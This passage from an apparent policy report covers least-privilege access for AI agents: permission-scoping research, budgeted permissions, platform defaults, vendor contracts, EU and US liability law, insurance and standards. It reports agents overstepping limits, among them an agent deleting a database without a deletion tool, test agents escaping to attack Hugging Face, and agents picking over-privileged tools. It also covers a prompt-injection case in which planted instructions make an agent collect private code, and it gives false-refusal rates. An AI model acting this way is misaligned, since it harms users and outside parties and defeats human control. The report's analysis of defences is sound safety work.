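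In tests, the system allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 manipulated calls. But every participating service would have to run a language model, and the design assumes that the user's request is unambiguous. That is true of "Pay a quarter of my balance", which determines a single payment, but "Fix the failing build" doesn't determine which files the agent should edit, so GitHub would have little to compare the edits with.

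### Permissions computed from the request

Another approach leaves the services as they are and puts a program between them and the agent. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with no permissions and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. The agent submits a plan, the program calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers it, and the user approves or rejects that set. The program then blocks any call outside the set. It added only 1–6% to running time, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it needed the user's confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user. It also can't stop misuse within an approved scope, so an agent allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

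*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a system that sets an agent's permissions without involving the user. Before the agent starts, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent gets a permission only if the model predicts it and the limits for the user's department allow it. Fixed rules then break up dangerous pairs of permissions, for example by removing web requests from an agent that can also read a database.

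The September 2026 evaluation used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task specified which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. The department limits alone cut that score by an average of 27.9%, and adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%.

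The 84.4% overstates the system's performance because it also counts needed permissions that the system withheld. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The permissions the model did grant are more informative. They totaled about 4.9 points per task, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary. However, the model withheld at least one needed permission on 21% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for companies should do this on fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were needed) at 90% or more. No version met both conditions. On the same job, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one on 42%, nearly twice the smaller model's rate.

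The fixed rules made no difference when the model was working. Without the model, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6–31% of the legitimate tasks there. Every test task was legitimate, so it is unclear how the model would handle a description that an attacker had tampered with.

A company would have to run this system itself. Training the model took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, so labeling hundreds of example tasks probably costs more. Noyan thinks finer permissions would now help more than a better model, because a single permission covers reading any database, however sensitive its contents.

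These calculations also assume that a smallest set of permissions exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against published permission tables. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud services, there was no single smallest set, and the same was true of 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. To read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use a scope covering 286 operations in 10 services, some of which change data. Or it can use a read-only scope covering 565 operations in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the company is more afraid of damage or of leaks. (Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages may differ for real work.)

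### An identity for each agent

Organizations that deploy agents can also give each one its own account instead of an employee's login or a shared service account. Microsoft (2026) advises them to name a person responsible for the account, write down its purpose, and assign it a permanent role with few permissions. If a task requires more access, the agent gets it only until the work is done. With separate accounts, an administrator can shut off one misbehaving agent without locking out an employee, and investigators can tell the agent's actions from a person's.

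But the account has narrow access only if somebody assigns it a narrow role, and Microsoft warns that a broad role granted for a pilot can remain in place after the pilot ends. Somebody also has to design and review a role for every agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a sensible starting point, with a read-only identity for ordinary work and a separate, narrow identity that carries out approved changes. This design makes write access a separate choice, and the deployer in the worked example would have turned it down if given that choice. Read access still needs thought, because too much exposes private data, but agents that could see too little made decisions from incomplete information.

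Separate identities can also share a weakness. In Microsoft's Entra identity system, a "blueprint" holds the credentials for the agent identities created under it, and Compass Security warns that stealing those credentials may compromise all of them. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that several narrow agents can together amount to a broad one. If one agent reads private files and writes summaries to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and emails customers, private data can leave the company even though neither agent could send it out alone.

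### Connections with fewer tools

A service can narrow access at its own end by offering agents only selected tools. GitHub's server could give someone who wants summaries the two tools for reading issues and leave out the other 38 or so. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* gives a commercial reason to do this: a model offered fewer tools has fewer tokens (units of text, not access keys) to process, which costs less. Okta sells software that does the filtering, but this is still one of the few cases where narrower access could lower a customer's bill.

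Hiding a tool from an agent doesn't reduce the permissions of the access token behind it. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database without a deletion tool. A short list of tools protects a service only if the agent has no other way to reach it, which is hard to guarantee when a coding agent can run commands.

Someone also has to decide which permissions to leave out. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents by running a task with all the requested permissions and again with one removed. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, even if the agent used it the first time, so usage logs can't identify such permissions. The method requires an extra run for each permission, and the findings may not apply to the next task.

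### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system that combines several of these ideas. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the agent always holds and an outer limit on what it can be granted. Between the two, the agent can request timed extensions, which use points from a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how many points an extension uses before it chooses a plan, and it can return a permission early to stop using points. If the budget runs out, all extensions end. When the agent doesn't have enough points for a request, the system refers the request to the owner.

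The basic price per minute is

price = m × (total weight of the extra permissions held).

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier m is 1.5 if the agent has one element of the "lethal trifecta" (untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside) and 3 if it has two. The system refuses to grant the third, whatever the budget.

Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Because it has read untrusted text, reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points a minute. Writing to the repository opens a channel to the outside, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute. If the agent requested both at the start for 20 minutes, it would use 240 points.

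In the paper's example, the agent instead reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 points. It then holds both permissions for six minutes and returns them. This uses 84 points, at about 14 a minute (repeated requests raise the rate slightly), for a total of 93. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions promptly, since an agent that requested both at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes would have used 144.

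Prices matter less during an attack. In another of the paper's examples, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code, and the budget runs out after it has gained access to eight repositories. This limit offers little protection because an agent can copy a repository in seconds. The attack fails because the system won't let an agent that has handled both untrusted text and private code publish anything in the same session, even after it gives up its access. The same rule would stop a developer from using the agent to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

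Someone has to build the program that issues permissions and route every connection through it. The program can't charge for a token it has no record of, such as the one in the file at PocketOS. Elastic least privilege is still a proposal that hasn't been field-tested, and the figures above come from a short simulation with illustrative settings.

The idea of pricing access goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed measuring access to secret documents in units of risk, with one unit equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one electronic document for one day. Researchers who developed the idea worried that constant decisions about prices would burden employees. They wouldn't burden software, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter software, so an agent may have no reason to save its budget.

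### Showing agents what each tool can do

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents respond to this kind of information in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They ran eight models under five conditions on the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios described earlier, in which every weaker tool fails the first time. In the first condition, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In the second, the agent got an instruction to prefer least privilege and to retry weaker tools before using stronger ones. The third combined the label and the instruction, the fourth had neither, and the fifth had an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

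Qwen3.5-397B improved the most.

| Information given | Used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

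Privilege labels alone cut premature use of stronger tools by 19.3 percentage points, the largest drop for any model. But the agent typically tried each weaker tool once and then used a stronger one anyway, so the share of scenarios it finished safely hardly rose. Adding the instruction raised that share to 51.1%, and the instruction alone accounts for most of the gain. GPT-5.2 reached a higher share, 68.9%, with the instruction alone, and adding labels lowered it to 65.8%.

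Labels are easy to add, but someone trustworthy has to write them. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, replacing 30% of the cost labels with random numbers left most of the benefit intact. This result is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also suggests an agent may rely on a false label on a dangerous tool.

Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios, which a narrower token would have prevented. But an agent may legitimately hold both a weak tool and a strong one, and a token that allows both can't make it choose the weak one. Labels and instructions can improve that choice, so they are useful alongside enforcement, though not as a substitute for it. *SudoBench* (2026) supports a similar approach, in which software enforces the refusals that a program can check and better training reduces models' failures on requests that users have authorized.

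### When an agent cannot know what it needs

The main objection to narrow defaults is that general-purpose agents often discover what access they need only as they work. An agent fixing a build may find that the fault is in another repository. Predicting permissions from the task description doesn't solve this, because the description doesn't mention that repository. MiniScope and elastic least privilege handle it better because the agent can ask for more access partway through, and elastic least privilege can grant the request without interrupting anyone. A read-only identity also helps, because the agent can find out which write permission it needs before asking for it.

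False refusals are the more serious practical problem. If an agent does 20 tasks a day and 21% of them lack a permission, its user has to sort out about four problems a day. At five minutes each, they take 20 minutes, which the user could avoid by giving the agent one broad token. Automated checks can be just as annoying. In the coding-agent tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code's check wrongly blocked 19 of 52 actions. The restricted agents in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues often looked for another way to finish, but they cost more and failed more often.

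What users see after a refusal matters because it can lead them to grant too much access. Some AWS customers made storage buckets public to get rid of an error message. A good refusal would offer the smallest extra permission needed to continue, for that task only, and make it easier to choose than a permanent grant.

The software also has to cope with access that changes. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how the company followed security guidance and had its server request only the scope each operation required. One client replaced its old scopes with the new ones and got stuck in an endless loop of requests. According to Descope, the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has clients request old and new scopes together. That should prevent the loop, but an agent's access then tends to grow until its token expires, which makes short expiry times more important.

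### What the platforms ship today

The major platforms have adopted only parts of these designs as defaults. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. Under a draft of the protocol, clients should request only the scopes they need, starting with those the server specifies. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but a developer in a hurry could include every scope, leaving the user with a broad token like GitHub's classic one.

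Microsoft's identity system supports narrow roles and temporary additional access, but Microsoft says it allows every token request from an agent identity unless the customer sets a policy to block unapproved ones. The token carries only the permissions assigned to that identity. Without such a policy, however, an attacker who takes over the identity can reach everything those permissions cover.

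In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that people connecting Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude approved a fixed set of permissions once and were not asked to confirm later calls. ChatGPT has since added the action controls described earlier but still bundles the permissions for each Google app. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, which has separate switches for write tools, is closer to a narrow default. Other recent changes, such as Claude Code's auto mode and Railway's delay on deletions, check or postpone an action but don't reduce what the token behind it permits.

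A better default wouldn't always require new technology. Gmail already has 14 scopes, by Xu's count. When the user connects an account, an agent could ask only for permission to read email, then ask for permission to send it the first time the user wants something sent. Android apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions in roughly this way for about a decade.

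## Liability, insurance and purchasing rules

An agent's vendor would have to do some engineering work to request Gmail permissions one at a time, and it might lose some customers. Whether vendors do this depends partly on how much they would have to pay after a loss. They would usually pay little today, because their contracts leave most of the loss with the customer.

### Who pays under the vendors' contracts

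OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) treat an agent's access as the user's decision and make the user responsible for what the agent does with it. The user must also set "appropriate limits" and review the agent's actions. This is fair when the user can choose how much access to give, but ChatGPT bundles its Gmail permissions, so the user can only decide whether to connect Gmail.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. They also cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and rule out compensation for lost data, profits or goodwill. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even to negligence and to damage Anthropic could have foreseen. Caps of about a year's fees are common in business software, though large customers can sometimes negotiate higher ones.

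Suppose the company in the worked example pays its vendor $200,000 a year, $120,000 for the narrow agent and $80,000 for broad access. After a $10 million loss, such a cap would limit the vendor's payment to $200,000, or 2% of the damage, and the exclusion for lost data might reduce it to nothing. With the cap, broad access adds $80,000 a year to the vendor's fees and at most $6,800 to its expected payments (a 4% chance of paying $200,000 minus a 1% chance of paying $120,000). The vendor would refuse to provide broad access only if it had to bear more than about 27% of the damage.

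For beta and preview products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the liability cap to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. A vendor has good reason to limit its liability for software it is still testing. But customers also know least about the risks at that stage, and the access they grant for a trial often remains in place after the trial ends.

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so a patient whose records leak could still try to sue the vendor. But Anthropic's business customers agree to defend it against outsiders' claims related to data they provided, and to pay any resulting judgment. An agent sends the records it reads to the model, so the deploying organization could have to cover the vendor's costs from a leak. The customer's obligation has no cap, but it doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract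 or violation of law. Anthropic gives its customers similar protection only against intellectual property claims.

Vendors need some limit on their liability at current prices. With broad access, a vendor with 1,000 such customers would earn $200 million a year, while the customers' expected losses would be $400 million. With narrow access, the vendor would earn $120 million and the losses would be $100 million. A vendor that had to pay for these losses would therefore have a strong reason to narrow its agents' access or raise its prices.

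### Whether the customer can prevent more of the harm

The usual defense of these contracts is that the deploying organization can prevent harm most easily. It knows which files are sensitive, decides which accounts to connect and can keep its own backups. But it can choose only from the permissions that the vendor and the connected services offer. PocketOS could not have chosen a token limited to domains if Railway didn't offer one. It would be reasonable to hold vendors responsible for the access their products request by default and for the permissions they bundle, and deployers for any access they add.

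The division of liability also matters when one company understands the risk better than the other. Suppose the vendor and the deployer together have to pay for everyone's losses. Broad access adds $300,000 in expected losses, which the vendor knows, but the deployer expects only half that amount. The access is worth $200,000 to the deployer before fees. If the deployer bears the whole loss, it expects to pay $150,000, so the vendor can still make the sale by cutting its price. If the vendor bears the whole loss, it has to charge at least $300,000 to cover it, which is more than the access is worth to the deployer. The sale stops once the vendor bears more than a third of the loss.

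This assumes that the vendor knows the true risk, which is plausible after a few years with a thousand customers but much less so for a new product. It also assumes that victims can recover their losses from one of the two companies, which depends on the law.

### European law

A new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person still has to prove that they suffered damage and that a defect caused it, though courts may presume some of this in difficult technical cases. A vendor can't exclude this liability by contract. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

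Excess permissions could count as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider foreseeable uses and cybersecurity requirements. If an agent that sorts email requires permission to delete every file in an account, and a competing product works without it, a claimant would have a fairly good argument. The argument is weaker if the product started with narrow access and the user widened it.

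But the directive doesn't cover most of the losses described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A family could claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, nor could a driver who lost only the price of a hotel because of a missing booking. Stolen records are also hard to claim for, because copying data doesn't destroy it and a loss of privacy alone isn't enough.

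When the directive does apply, a mistake by the deploying organization doesn't reduce the compensation a vendor owes the victim, though the victim's own carelessness can.

For leaks of personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more useful. It requires organizations to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose, and it lets people claim compensation when a violation harms them. An agent that can read every customer's file to answer one customer could therefore put its deployer in breach. The main duties fall on the organization that decides why and how to use the data, which will usually be the deployer, but a vendor that processes data on the deployer's behalf also has security duties.

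The Cyber Resilience Act regulates product design directly. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties take effect, products must have a secure default configuration, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and process only the data their purpose requires. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

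The act doesn't spell out least privilege for agents, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide whether requesting access to every repository is a secure default. The act applies to products, including installed software and the remote processing that products depend on. A coding agent on a laptop should therefore be covered, but an agent that exists only as a cloud service may not be. Victims can't claim damages under the act itself, but they could use a violation in a product liability case, because courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question.

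### American law

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency is investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Harm to third parties would often be unavoidable in this sense, since they can't avoid an agent they don't know about.

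The FTC has treated excess permissions as an unfair practice. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of giving every employee access to every customer's videos, whether or not the job required it. Ring settled for $5.8 million. The case involved human employees and the settlement doesn't bind any court, but the same complaint would make sense if a company gave an AI agent that access.

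California's case against OpenAI is less directly relevant. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in a flawed environment. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and makes the externality argument that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments.

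California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an order to stop the practices, repayment of victims' losses, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the penalties would be little more than $200,000 per defendant, although courts can count violations in other ways. The repayments and the order could cost much more.

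OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has faced this problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations. Even if California wins, a court could easily distinguish experimental models with their protections removed from a commercial agent whose customer approved its access. Other states are considering similar arguments. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states, and City & State PA (2026) quotes a letter in which attorneys general warn that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws.

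Victims can also sue for negligence. American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. In the worked example, refusing all of the broad access gives up $200,000 in value and avoids $300,000 in expected loss, so granting it would be negligent. The two parts give different answers. Refusing read access gives up $120,000 to avoid $60,000, so granting it would be reasonable. Refusing write access gives up only $80,000 to avoid $240,000.

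Real cases will be harder to decide because nobody will know the probabilities. Many courts also refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Showing that everyone else grants agents the same access isn't a complete defense. In 1932 Hand held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios weren't yet standard in the industry.

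### What insurers can price

Insurance could turn an uncertain future loss into a premium that a company pays now. Some insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, began offering optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several types of management and professional cover. These exclusions leave deployers with more of the loss, which should make them more careful if they know about the exclusions.

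Other companies sell insurance that depends on the customer's controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a technical standard and audits. Cyber insurers did something similar after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, when many began to require two-step login (a second proof of identity besides a password).

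Those demands probably changed behavior, because two-step login was cheap and an insurer could refuse to cover a company without it. In a 2022 survey of 5,600 IT professionals by the security company Sophos, 97% of organizations with cyber insurance said they had improved their defenses to get better insurance terms. However, Sophos sells such defenses, the answers are self-reported, and "improved" could mean a staff training course. Ransomware had also given companies their own reasons to act.

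An insurer also has to know whether the company did what it promised. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. According to Travelers, the company had signed a form stating that it used two-step login for remote and administrator access, but the insurer learned only after the attack that just the firewall was protected that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

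Permissions are harder to check than logins because they change more often. Suppose insurers cover the deployer's half of the $10 million loss in the worked example and charge exactly the expected cost. Suppose also that half of their customers use narrow access and half use broad.

| | Narrow access | Broad access | Extra cost of broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium if the insurer can see permissions | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
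| Premium if it can't | $125,000 | $125,000 | $0 |

If the insurer can see permissions, the deployer must pay $150,000 more in premiums for access that is worth $120,000 to it, so it refuses the access. Even a deployer that sees only half of the risk refuses, because the premium reflects the full risk. If the insurer can't see permissions, insurance makes the problem worse, because the deployer no longer bears the added loss and has no reason to refuse. A deployer that knew the true risk would then turn the access down only if its deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays itself) exceeded $4 million.

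Insurers could use software to check for a few clear warning signs, even though they can't easily judge which permissions each agent needs. The signs include an account-wide token, tokens that never expire, and the ability to delete backups. An insurer could charge more for each one, or refuse to pay for a deleted database if the agent could also delete its backups. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect that companies will be able to insure only the work they can verify, and that vendors will sell guarantees along with their agents.

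Insurance can't replace liability to third parties, because even accurate premiums reflect only the losses that the insured company would otherwise have to pay. If a customer can't recover anything for leaked records, the deployer's insurer has no reason to charge for that harm.

### What buyers ask for

A buyer can refuse a bad product without waiting for a court or an insurer. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 80% named over-privileged access as a concern about agents. Okta reports that 98% will consider agent controls when they renew important software, but only 17% called the controls a significant requirement. Another 59% expected the controls to have a strong positive influence on their decision, and 22% expected a moderate one.

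Okta sells identity software and promotes Cross App Access, a protocol that lets a company approve, limit and revoke connections between apps from one place. It also reports that 76% of respondents consider this protocol a critical or strong influence on their purchases. The 17% and 59% it reports for agent controls in general also add up to 76%, so the two claims seem to come from one question. The survey is better evidence that buyers worry about access than that they would reject a popular agent because of it.

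A vendor can also easily satisfy a stated preference for "least privilege" on paper by describing its agent's purpose so broadly that every permission seems necessary. The buyer can then file the answer without testing it. A more useful contract would require the vendor to name the task each permission is for and to offer write access separately. The buyer could also insist that the agent pass its pilot with the same access it will have in production. The vendor would then have a reason to make its narrow settings work before the sale, when it most wants to satisfy the buyer.

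Large buyers can demand narrow access settings more easily than small ones, but their demands can also help a vendor's other customers if the vendor puts those settings in its standard product. Similarly, the payment card industry's security standard, which businesses accept by contract when they handle card payments, already requires them to limit software accounts to the privileges the software needs. Such a rule applies even to small companies that could never have negotiated it themselves.

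### Official standards for agent identity

The US government is a very large buyer, and its own security rules already cover AI agents in principle. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalog of controls that federal agencies use. For systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, the catalog requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents well.

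NIST began to address agents specifically in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asked how organizations should identify agents, record their actions and link them to the people responsible, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It proposed a project to demonstrate solutions with existing standards such as OAuth. A concept paper imposes no duties, but the resulting guidance could give courts, insurers and buyers a common idea of reasonable care.

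Detailed standards would also burden small vendors. If compliance costs every vendor $200,000 a year, that is $200 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and $20,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. The largest vendors might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum level of safety increases safety investment, but that a strict minimum lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market.

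It would be better to base the requirements on the access a product requests than to exempt small vendors, because a ten-person company can hold an access token for a hospital's records. A vendor whose agent only reads a calendar would have little to prove, while one whose agent could change medical records would have to pay for an audit. Small vendors could comply cheaply by requesting less access, but only if the services that hold the data offer narrow permissions, so the first requirements should probably apply to those services.
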